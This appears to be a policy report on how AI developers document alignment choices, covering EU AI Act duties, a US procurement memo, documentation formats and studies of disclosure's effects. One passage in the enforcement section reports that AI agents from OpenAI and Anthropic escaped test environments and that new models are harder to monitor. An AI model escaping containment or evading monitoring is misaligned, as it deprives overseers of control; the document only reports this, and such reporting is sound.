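| Type and origin of the data | Tick boxes | Yes | Yes |

For the first item, the developer describes its "key design choices, assumptions made and what the model is designed to optimise for". A good answer for InstructGPT would have mentioned the instruction to put helpfulness first. The form's sample answer is much vaguer, describing post-training on "a dataset of human preferences" to "align the model with human values" without specifying which humans. For the annotation item, the developer describes methods and resources, which could include the annotators' instructions and locations, but the item does not mention their languages, their backgrounds or how often they agreed. A developer could probably fill in the whole form and disclose less about its annotators than OpenAI did in 2022. The AI Office can ask for more, but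 only what it needs for its tasks under the Act.

Deployers get none of this automatically. The European Commission's *Annex XII* has no item on design choices, the reasons for them or what the model is optimised for. Its only item on training data requires information "including the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". Only the authorities receive information on the mix of languages.

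Signatories of the Code promise to give deployers additional information on request if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits, normally within 14 days and subject to protection for trade secrets. A company building a chatbot for Bengali-speaking patients in Brussels could reasonably argue that it needs to know how much Bengali the training data contained, but it would find it harder to argue that it needs the annotators' instructions.

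Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these documentation duties if they meet certain conditions, unless the model is among the most advanced. Some small open projects already publish more than the form requires, but the exemption also covers those that publish only weights and basic technical details.

Annex IV, which covers high-risk systems such as software for screening job applicants, deals more directly with effects on different groups. The European Commission's text requires the company that builds such a system to document the reasons and assumptions behind its design choices, "including with regard to persons or groups of persons" on whom the system will be used. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 for most such systems. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know how that model's annotators were chosen. An authority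 checking the system can request the model developer's account of its training choices, so it could know more about the model than the company that built the system.

### The behaviour specification as a report to the regulator

Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Systemic risk is roughly a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, another part of the Code, was drafted by experts who assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

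Signatories with such a model send the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.1 of the chapter covers the model's training method and data, at a high level, as well as its intended behaviour. The developer must supply four things:

- the principles it wants the model to follow;
- how the model should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions;
- the topics on which the model should refuse instructions;
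- the system prompt.

A developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on sale, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days in return for an interim report. The developer must update the report if something, such as further post-training, seriously undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable.

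The public can expect much less. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but it need not include the principles or the system prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic go further by publishing their behaviour specifications.

Measure 7.1 leaves open how detailed a specification must be. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief for the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that the specification is part of a report on systemic risk, so it is meant to help the AI Office judge whether the developer's safeguards fit the risks. Chan derives four criteria for an adequate specification from this purpose.

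The first is that the specification should include every intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk. An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, for example, had no principles on how independently the model may act, which affects the risk of losing control of the model. Regulators could look for such omissions by comparing the specification with the company's other documents. If a developer tests its model for sycophancy, it presumably intends the model not to be sycophantic, so the specification should include that.

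Second, the specification should be detailed enough to avoid ambiguity. A rule against helping people obtain chemical weapons, for example, is ambiguous if it leaves unclear whether the model may give general facts about them. Third, the specification should explain how the model ought to handle significant conflicts, such as between honesty and withholding dangerous information. Covering every conflict would be hopeless, since the 405 rules that Xie and colleagues counted in OpenAI's Model Spec form more than 80,000 pairs, and Chan does not expect developers to do so.

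The fourth criterion is that developers should submit the system prompts of all their own products that use the model. This is the most disputable of the four, because the Code refers to "the system prompt" in the singular. Chan's main reason is that a single prompt can be misleading. For example, the prompt for xAI's Grok 4 chatbot told the model to take a non-partisan view of certain political questions, but the API prompt did not. If the AI Office rejected this reading, it could probably still request the other prompts under the Code's documentation rules. It could also compare them with prompts that outsiders have extracted, though these are not always reliable. Chan does not think developers have to submit prompts written by deployers, so an instruction added by a museum or a religious advice service would not appear in the report.

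The brief is one researcher's unofficial interpretation, but its argument from purpose is persuasive. It also shows how narrow the duty is. A specification could meet all four criteria without explaining how the model should answer the question about polygamy or mentioning gaps between dialects. The chapter lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, but a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and Ryan and colleagues found the dialect gaps in small models.

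### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Procedural rules adopted on 20 July cover how the Commission may gain access to models for its tests (summarised by Sorainen, 2026).

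Developers must comply with the Act even if they don't sign the Code, which is voluntary. Chan notes that the Commission expects those who don't sign to explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code. They therefore still have to address intended behaviour.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, is probably closer to the events. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of the content used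 to train their models.

That summary is the main document on training that the Act requires developers to publish. It helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, but developers do not have to explain in it why they preferred one kind of answer to another. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the Act's other new rules for the public, which require companies to inform chatbot users that they are dealing with AI and to label deepfakes. Those rules do not require developers to explain how they shaped a chatbot's answers.

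On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that companies had answered the first requests and that the Office was analysing the replies. She called requests for information the first step and said formal investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had sent the Office incident reports, but it had learned of some cases from the press.

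According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the November questions also covered reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged the EU to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

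Their point also applies to alignment. An official who reads that a developer recruited a diverse group of annotators can't confirm it from the form alone. The questions made public so far concern security, incidents, monitoring and copyright, which are sensible priorities after a year in which agents escaped. But it isn't yet clear from them how the AI Office would treat a vague answer about annotators or training objectives.

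Companies that build on general-purpose models can push for better answers by reporting developers' suspected breaches to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for this. The office has a separate channel for whistleblowers and treats reports as confidential.

### What American agencies must request

The American government has instead set requirements through its own purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or they are otherwise readily accessible to the user. Because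 of this exception, compliance depends partly on openness, though it is unclear whether a published behaviour specification would be enough.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into instructions for agencies. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and buy, and his memorandum is known as M-26-04. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the same requirements to them where practicable. Every agency seeking to buy a language model must request at least four things from the vendor:

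- the acceptable use policy;
- model, system or data cards;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

Only the cards are likely to contain anything about alignment, and vendors do not have to supply all three kinds. Most developers already publish some kind of card, so the minimum may give an agency little beyond what is already public.

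The optional requests go much further. An agency that needs more information can ask what the developer did in pre-training and post-training that affects factual accuracy. It can ask for system prompts, particularly those for questions where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also request the types of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and benchmark scores, in some cases across several languages. The agency can ask a vendor that resells another company's model to disclose the vendor's own changes, such as fine-tuning, filters or added instructions. This is one of the few official requests that cover changes made to a model between the original developer and the customer.

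Two other optional items concern foreign influence. Agencies can ask which training or development took place outside the United States, and in which countries. If that includes annotation, an agency could learn where the annotators worked, but not what instructions they had. Agencies can also ask whether anyone modified the model to comply with another government's rules. A developer that changed its model's refusals to satisfy the AI Act might then have to explain this to the agency.

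These requests focus on accuracy and political bias. None covers who chose the objectives, who rated the answers or how the developer combined the ratings, so an agency serving speakers of many English dialects would have to write its own questions.

Vought tells agencies to mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a vendor's contract if it refuses to correct a known violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

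### The case for flexible requests, and its critics

The government wants its models to give reliable answers free of what the order calls ideological agendas, but agencies have good reason not to request the same documents for every purchase. They often buy through resellers, who may not have access to the developer's records. They also use models for different purposes. A tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents needs to be accurate, but its political neutrality hardly matters, whereas a public chatbot may need more scrutiny. Vought also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as weights. A long list of required documents could discourage vendors from bidding without helping an agency choose between them.

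Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy organisation, welcomes the memorandum's aims but considers its controls too weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects first that the memorandum sets no required level of detail for the cards, so vendors can give generic answers that agencies will struggle to compare. This objection is well founded, because the optional requests help only if an agency's purchasing staff know they need them. The memorandum could let agencies choose which questions to ask and still set how fully vendors must answer.

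Hickok also objects that agencies will rely on vendors' own tests. A company has an obvious interest in the result and can tune a model to score well on a known benchmark. According to Hickok, an earlier memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, requires independent evaluation. M-26-04 does not mention this requirement, which may still apply because M-26-04 complements the earlier memorandum rather than replacing it, but repeating it would have removed the doubt.

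Existing contracts are another weak point. Agencies should add the new terms to these contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend a contract. Hickok calls this a massive loophole because most leading developers already had government contracts. She says xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, which would run until about March 2027. "Loophole" seems fair for that period, but her claim that existing contracts get a "free pass" is too strong, because the terms should apply once an agency extends a contract.

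Hickok is also concerned that complaints go to the vendor, who then decides what to do about them. That is true of the feedback mechanism in the minimum list, but agencies must also set up processes for their own staff to report answers that violate the principles. Hickok does not discuss this requirement. Members of the public who use an agency's chatbot are not guaranteed such a process.

Her most important objection for outsiders is that agencies do not have to publish what they receive. A citizen who gets a strange answer from a government chatbot may be unable to find out which model produced it, let alone what its system prompt was. Vought's requirements serve the agency as a buyer, which can choose well without publishing the vendor's documents. But the memorandum's title names greater public trust as a goal, and documents that the public can't read seem unlikely to achieve it.

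### State laws on frontier models

American states have focused on catastrophic harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a short report with each new model. The largest of these developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from them of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows the same approach.

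These laws cover alignment decisions only indirectly. A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about weapons may have to describe this as a safeguard, but it doesn't have to disclose its annotators, example answers or system prompt. The report California requires must list the languages a model supports, but a developer can list Bengali without revealing how well the model handles it or whether any Bengali speaker judged its answers.

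### Who receives what

The most detailed information about alignment goes to officials, and what the public receives is mostly about other subjects.

| Instrument | Alignment decisions covered | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | Stages of training, key choices and reasons, what the model is optimised for, annotation methods | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| AI Act, Annex XII | None directly; type, origin and processing of data | Deployers |
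| AI Act, training summary | None directly; content used in training | Public |
| AI Act, Annex IV (from December 2027) | Design choices for high-risk systems, including assumptions about groups of people | Authorities |
| Code of Practice, Measure 7.1 | Principles, priorities, refusals, system prompt | AI Office |
| Code of Practice, public summary | Safeguards against systemic risk, at a high level | Public, where necessary |
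| M-26-04, minimum | Whatever the developer's cards contain | Purchasing agency |
| M-26-04, optional | Post-training that affects accuracy, system prompts, filters, bias tests, resellers' changes | Purchasing agency, if it asks |
| California's frontier law | Safeguards against catastrophic risk; supported languages | Public |

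## What full documentation would contain

No existing format covers every decision made in turning a base model into a finished product. Researchers have designed separate formats for documenting data, trained models and rewards, so a developer who wanted to document alignment fully would have to combine them.

### Five proposals to build on

The model card designed by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections, from basic details of the model to caveats. The most useful sections here cover intended users, uses the developer rules out, and test results for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the ruled-out uses on warning labels for food and toys. They also want results for combinations of characteristics, and cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company with many female and many Black employees could not have discriminated against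 Black women, but General Motors had hired only White women as secretaries and only Black men for its factories. Similarly, a model could work well for most Nigerians and most older people but fail older Nigerians.

Mitchell and colleagues left annotators' identity, instructions, pay and rate of agreement out of model cards, intending separate documentation of the data to cover them.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a format for such documentation, the datasheet, named after the sheets that come with electronic components. It consists of questions about a dataset's purpose, collection, labelling and maintenance. Several suit preference data well, such as who collected it, how much they were paid, and which tasks it should not be used for.

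Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about two years, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. They reworded questions that invited a yes or no. They also found that teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these were spread through the form instead of grouped at the end. Both lessons apply to documenting alignment. For example, a form could ask "Who were the annotators?", which requires a description, instead of "Did you use diverse annotators?"

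*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) introduced a documentation format specifically for language data. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out the third version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. This version requires a standard tag and a prose description for every language variety. McMillan-Major and Bender consider "American English" too broad and suggest "Northeastern American English" where that is accurate. The tag for Nigerian English is en-NG, but a good description would add whether the writers came from, say, Lagos or Kano, and whether they mixed in Nigerian Pidgin.

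A data statement also describes the people who wrote the annotators' guidelines. If a model wrote the text or judged it, the statement should, where possible, describe the people behind that model's training data. A developer that uses GPT-4 as a judge could not do this, because OpenAI has not published the information. The developer would have to write "unknown", which McMillan-Major and Bender prefer to omitting the entry.

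Datasheets and data statements document the data, and model cards document the model. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a third format, the Reward Report, to document what a system is trained to maximise. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed the format further. The developer lists everything that goes into the reward and explains how it scaled and combined the parts into one number. It also lists *oversight metrics*, which it monitors but does not reward, such as differences in performance between demographic groups. A Reward Report on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have included the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, ideally, sycophancy as an oversight metric.

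Gilbert and colleagues gave three reasons why a new model card for each version would not be enough. The effects of a deployed system change over time, and successive updates can undo earlier efforts to reduce harm. Model cards don't record why a developer chose a method or what evidence would make the developer reconsider. And the model may change while the interface people use stays the same. The second reason is the most convincing, because a developer could address much of the other two by adding a dated list of changes to its model card.

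Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. Meta had already published model cards for it, but the Reward Report included further questions, such as how often Meta would retrain the language model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation.

The proposal closest to preference tuning is a list of items for auditors by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It has four parts:

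- **Human feedback:** the base model's training data, how the developer selected and trained annotators, how it chose the examples they judged, what form their judgments took, and how it checked quality and consistency.
- **Reward model:** the formula used to fit it, how the developer treated disagreement, and test results, including deliberate attempts to make the reward model fail.
- **Final model:** test results, including tests for risky capabilities such as deceiving people.
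- **Safety measures:** internal and external audits, expected risks, and plans for finding and correcting failures after release.

The items are meant to reveal risks, such as malicious or unrepresentative annotators. The list omits SFT data and the languages and dialects involved, both of which matter a great deal to a buyer in Lagos.

We combined these five proposals into the ten fields below. We also added system prompts and results after every training stage, which none of the proposals covers. Ryan and colleagues' recommendation to report on the whole alignment pipeline supports including those results. The list overlaps with the ten questions in Chalkidis's survey but includes more on release settings, results and later changes.

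### Objectives and example answers

All the entries in the next three tables are made up. The usable entries describe one imaginary customer-service model.

| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and approval | "Helpful, honest and harmless" | If a request breaks the shop's policy, the model explains the policy and offers to fetch a person. The heads of product and customer support approved this rule on 3 March 2026, after comments from staff in Lagos. | Did the developer intend this refusal, and who can change the rule? |
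| Example answers | "A diverse mix of high-quality data" | 60,000 dialogues, of which a named model generated 45,000 and support staff wrote 15,000. 55,200 are in English: 38,600 in standard American, 4,400 in Nigerian (en-NG) and 12,200 in unknown varieties. | Has the model learned from requests like my customers'? |

Almost every developer could truthfully write "helpful, honest and harmless", so the phrase doesn't help readers choose between models. An entry becomes useful if it specifies what the model should do when goals conflict, such as when pleasing a customer would mean breaking the shop's policy. It should also record who approved the rule, so that a customer-service manager who objects to it knows whose decision it was.

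Reporting only the share of example answers that are in "English" is too coarse. The 99.9% reported for UltraChat, for instance, could include any mix of dialects. The entry above lists the variety as unknown for about a fifth of the English dialogues. This is more useful than filling the gaps with a program's guesses, which readers could mistake for facts.

Developers should give counts as well as percentages so readers can catch mistakes, such as the misprinted share of Bengali in Ryan and colleagues' paper.

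Many SFT datasets are collections of older datasets. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend linking to the documentation of each immediate source and including enough detail for the data statement to make sense if a link breaks. For a mixture like Tülu 2's, that would mean a short entry for each of its eleven sources.

### Ratings and rewards

| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry | Question it answers |
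|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, guidelines and prompts | "Trained human experts" | 120 people, hired through a named supplier in February 2026: 50 in the United States, 40 in Nigeria and 30 in Britain. 36 use Nigerian English daily. They compared answers to 9,000 customer messages. The guidelines are public. | Could the annotators recognise a good answer to someone writing in Nigerian English? |
| Combining the ratings | "We ensured label quality" | Three people judged each pair of answers, and all three agreed on 58% of pairs. The developer kept all 27,000 votes, including ties. | Did the training data preserve disagreement? |
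| Reward source and training method | "RLHF" | DPO with β = 0.1, starting from the SFT version. The data was the 27,000 human votes and 50,000 judgments by a named version of another model, whose instructions are public. | Whose preferences changed the model, and how strongly? |

McMillan-Major and Bender suggest describing annotators by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status, first language, proficiency in the language of the data and relevant training. They would let the community concerned decide which categories make sense. Publishing this much detail about a small team could identify its members, so they advise describing the group as a whole and giving ranges where numbers are small. If annotators have not described themselves, the developer should estimate these characteristics from studies of a larger population, and should not infer gender from names.

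Lambert and colleagues raise two questions that even good demographic data cannot answer: whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether judging many answers in a row changes their preferences. If developers published their annotation guidelines, researchers could repeat the task with different instructions and compare the results. In 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the framing of the instructions affects a model.

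The source of the prompts belongs in the same field. A team that speaks Nigerian English can't contribute much if all the prompts came from customers in Ohio. When prompts come from a public app, Casper and colleagues also want to know how the developer prevented people from deliberately submitting harmful examples.

The entry on combining ratings should let others redo the calculation from the individual judgments, including ties. Xu and colleagues note that a tie can be a real preference. Forcing annotators to choose would hide that they found two answers equally good. Lambert and colleagues ask whether a judgment about health care should count the same as one about food. If the developer gave some topics more weight, the entry should list them.

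"RLHF" covers so many methods that it is nearly useless as a description. A useful entry gives β and the starting model, because the same ratings can produce quite different models depending on both. It also distinguishes human judgments from a model's. A developer that trains a separate reward model should add that model's test results by dialect. Lambert and colleagues point out that outsiders can probe a closed chatbot for faults but not a private reward model, which the developer may reuse to train its next chatbot.

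### Release, results and later changes

| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings at release | "Additional safeguards apply" | The full system prompt is public. A filter blocks card numbers. One model answers all requests. | Is the product my customers use the same as the one I tested? |
| Results by group and stage | "Strong performance in English" | Share of requests resolved in Nigerian English: 31% before SFT, 68% after SFT, 70% after preference tuning. In American English: 33%, 81%, 84%. Each figure is based on 500 requests of similar difficulty. | How well does the model serve my customers, and when did the gap appear? |
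| Intended and excluded users | "For users worldwide" | Retail customers writing in American, British or Nigerian English. Untested in Nigerian Pidgin. Unsuitable for medical or credit decisions. | Did the developer plan for my customers? |
| Known failures | "May make mistakes" | Often reads "flash me", which in Nigeria means "ring once and hang up", as a request for a photo. | What should I test or work around first? |
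| Version history | "Updated regularly" | 12 May 2026: the system prompt limits answers to 80 words. Requests resolved in Nigerian English fall from 70% to 61%. 19 May: the developer removes the limit. | What changed when the complaints began? |

The results show why a developer should test after each stage. The gap between the two varieties was 2 percentage points before SFT and 13 after it, so anyone trying to narrow the gap should look first at the example answers used in SFT. With 500 requests per group, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a 13-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the extra point after preference tuning could easily be.

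Results for one group also need a comparison, because a success rate of 70% might be excellent for difficult complaints and poor for questions about opening hours. The entry therefore includes American English for comparison, along with a statement that the requests were of similar difficulty, which a full annex would have to show.

The entries on intended users and known failures can easily fill up with disclaimers such as "may make mistakes", which protect the developer but don't help anyone choose a model. Specific failures are more useful. A deployer who reads that the model mishandles "flash me" can add a line to the system prompt or send such messages to a person. Gilbert and colleagues would also include whether users can contest a decision and how the developer handles those challenges, which matters to a customer whose refund the model has wrongly refused.

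The version history shows how a change in one field affected another. The word limit in May changed only the settings, but it lowered the results for Nigerian English. A reader who saw only the current settings and the original test results would not know about the week of lower results.

### Two models for customers in Nigeria

Suppose a company wants a model to answer customers who write in Nigerian English. It compares the public documentation of Zephyr, an open model from 2023, and GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Both have newer rivals, and Zephyr is far too weak for the job. I include Zephyr to show how documentation can help a buyer, because its developers published much of what they did and Ryan and colleagues tested it in Nigerian English at every stage.

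In the next table, "complete" means a buyer could use the entry without guessing, and "partial" means important details are missing. Published findings by outside researchers count towards the grades.

| Field | Zephyr | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and approval | Partial: an English chat assistant, without detailed rules | Partial: OpenAI's Model Spec is detailed, but the approving group is unnamed |
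| Example answers | Partial: a public dataset generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, 99.9% English, varieties unknown | Missing: no list of sources or languages |
| Annotators, guidelines and prompts | Partial: GPT-4 judged the answers, but the people who rated answers for GPT-4 are unknown | Missing |
| Combining the ratings | Complete: one judge, with all its judgments public | Missing |
| Reward source and training method | Complete: DPO on a public preference dataset | Partial: OpenAI has described kinds of reward signal, but not their weights |
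| Settings at release | Partial: whoever hosts the model chooses them | Partial: ChatGPT's full system prompt is unpublished, but companies using the API write their own instructions |
| Results by group and stage | Partial: outside tests in three varieties of English at every stage, on a guessing game | Missing: nothing by stage or variety of English |
| Intended and excluded users | Partial: English speakers, variety unspecified | Partial: rules on use, but no list of supported varieties |
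| Known failures | Partial: outside tests found losses in several languages | Partial: tests against the Model Spec, without a breakdown by language |
| Version history | Partial: the base, SFT and final versions are available | Partial: release notes |

The evidence for several of GPT-5's gaps comes from Chalkidis's survey and from the transparency index's scores for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI may have published a detail elsewhere that would improve a grade, but the general pattern is clear, since Zephyr has two complete entries and none missing, while GPT-5 has no complete entries and four missing.

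A company that chose by counting complete entries would pick Zephyr, which would almost certainly be a mistake. GPT-5 is much more capable, and its missing result for Nigerian English doesn't mean it performs badly on that dialect. The grades measure how much a buyer can learn about a model before testing it, not how well it will serve customers.

Of the entries that bear on the choice, the most relevant is Ryan and colleagues' guessing game, in which Zephyr's SFT version did worse with Nigerian speakers than with American ones. The company should treat this result as a warning, not a prediction, because guessing a secret word is very different from sorting out a late delivery.

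The entry on example answers is also useful, mainly because it shows the company what is unknown about the training data. Zephyr was trained on generated dialogues, and nobody has recorded which varieties of English they contain, so the company has no reason to assume that they include anything like its customers' messages. For GPT-5, the company can't even tell which sources OpenAI used. In both cases, it makes sense for the company to prioritise Nigerian English in its own tests.

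The best argument for GPT-5 in the documents is the Model Spec, which the company can use to check in advance whether its refund policy might conflict with a higher rule. Zephyr has nothing comparable, but the company can host it themselves, and the model will not change unless the company changes it.

Details of how GPT-4's judgments became preference data matter much less at this point. They would become important if the company wanted to retrain Zephyr or explain an odd pattern in its answers.

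No document can show the company how often either model would solve its customers' problems. To find out, it could take 400 past messages in Nigerian English, remove personal details, and ask people who know both varieties to rewrite them in American English without changing the request. It could then run both versions through the complete product with each model, including its system prompt and filters, and have staff who know Nigerian English grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

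Suppose one model resolves 80% of the original messages and 90% of the rewritten ones. The requests are the same, so the wording probably accounts for the gap.

Documentation also helps after the test. If Zephyr fails on the original messages, the company can search the model's example answers for similar requests and add some of its own. If GPT-5 fails, the company can rewrite its instructions or complain to OpenAI, but it cannot check whether the training examples caused the failure.

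### Three layers and who maintains them

A customer will not read ten detailed fields, and a developer may have good reasons not to publish all of them. Model cards already have the first problem. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

 A short public summary would help, provided that the details remain available to those who need them.

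| Layer | Main readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Users and other people the model affects | Purpose, who wrote and judged the answers, varieties tested, largest known gap, how to complain |
| Technical annex | Deployers and researchers | All ten fields, with counts, guidelines, test methods and results by stage |
| Confidential material | Auditors | Individual ratings that could identify people, private prompts, reward weights, supplier contracts |

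McMillan-Major and Bender recommend a summary of 60 to 100 words for a data statement, and the same length would work for a model. For the imaginary customer-service model, it might read:

> This model answers questions from retail customers in American, British and Nigerian English. Support staff and another AI model wrote the example answers, and 120 people in three countries rated its replies. In our tests it resolved 84 of every 100 requests in American English and 70 in Nigerian English. It sometimes misreads Nigerian expressions, and nobody has tested it on Nigerian Pidgin. If you think an answer is wrong, you can ask for a person. We last changed the model on 19 May 2026.

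The summary should also be available in the languages its readers use. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) requires an open licence for model cards and data cards, ideally one that allows adaptation. If the summary's licence allowed adaptation, a consumer group could translate it without waiting for the developer.

The confidential layer is for details that would expose annotators or help competitors. Casper and colleagues argue that developers can often describe safety measures without revealing how to copy them, and can show auditors the rest in private. A developer might use this layer to hide anything embarrassing. To limit that, the annex could list each item withheld and the reason, and the auditors could state publicly whether the summary and annex match the records they saw. A developer could still choose a lenient auditor, so it also matters who appoints and pays the auditors.

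Whoever controls a decision should keep its documentation up to date. The developer would maintain the fields on training, and the deployer those on its own system prompt, filters and tests. If the company in the example adds a rule about refunds, only the company can document it. Every version of the documentation needs a date, a named author and a link to the version of the model it describes.

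Developers should start writing early. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend drafting a data statement before collecting any data, since people forget why they made a decision. They also suggest that someone outside the project interview a team member, turning each field of the statement into a question. An outsider is more likely to notice that a phrase like "trained human experts" is uninformative.

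Gilbert and colleagues propose that the developer set a schedule for reviewing the report after release and define events that require an earlier update. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) likewise favours continued assessment after release over a fixed document. For the customer-service model, these events could include a new reward signal, a change to the system prompt, or a fall of more than 5 points in the results for any group. Gilbert and colleagues' own examples include giving a defined group of affected people the power to demand an audit. An association of Nigerian customers with that power could force a review even if the developer's figures looked fine.

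## Whom disclosure helps, and what it costs

Documentation improves outcomes only if somebody finds it, understands it, changes a decision because of it and chooses well. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time.

### Deployers choosing a model

Deployers have the best chance of completing all four steps. A company that learns a model's example answers contain no Nigerian English can test the model on its own customers' messages and choose another if the results are poor.

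The information is often missing. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing AI models, in October 2022. Only 32,111 had a model card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. The evaluations tended to give one result for a whole test set instead of results by group. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models had a card by 2025, but the median length was only 238 words.

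Liang and colleagues also tested whether more detailed model cards increase downloads. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards averaging about 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, in two batches. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models as a control group. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the controls. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group.

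The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this explanation is weak because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second batch. Even the 29% would show only that more people downloaded the models, perhaps because the new cards explained how to run them, and not that anyone had found a model that suited their users better.

A deployer's staff also have to understand the card. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten experts and 20 analysts who use such models at work without formal training in machine learning. One expert called the standard card fantastic for an engineer but was less sure about the engineer's client, and another complained about jargon. The researchers designed a card that lets readers try their own sentences and compare results for different groups, which would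 suit a company that has real customer messages to try. The interviews show what people found clear or confusing, but not whether they later chose better models.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, measured choices by having participants work through tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score that represented how well it would handle new cases. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only accuracy, and one group saw both.

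Seeing only accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems on offer. Participants who saw both scores also avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. This left them around 20% worse off than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues conclude that disclosure should aim to be actionable rather than complete. That is sensible advice, but the experiment doesn't show that the second score did any harm, because they tested full disclosure only in the market with the most bad systems, where accuracy scores alone helped least.

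Those participants already had reliable scores, but a company in Lagos has to find the scores first, and they may not be accurate for its customers.

### Users who read a warning

Few users will look up a model card, and many could not switch products even if they did. A pupil, for example, has to use the chatbot that the school bought. For such users, documentation can only change how much they rely on an answer, which helps if they become more doubtful of wrong answers without rejecting right ones.

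According to research summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026), explanations tend to make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas sources they can check make them rely less on incorrect ones.

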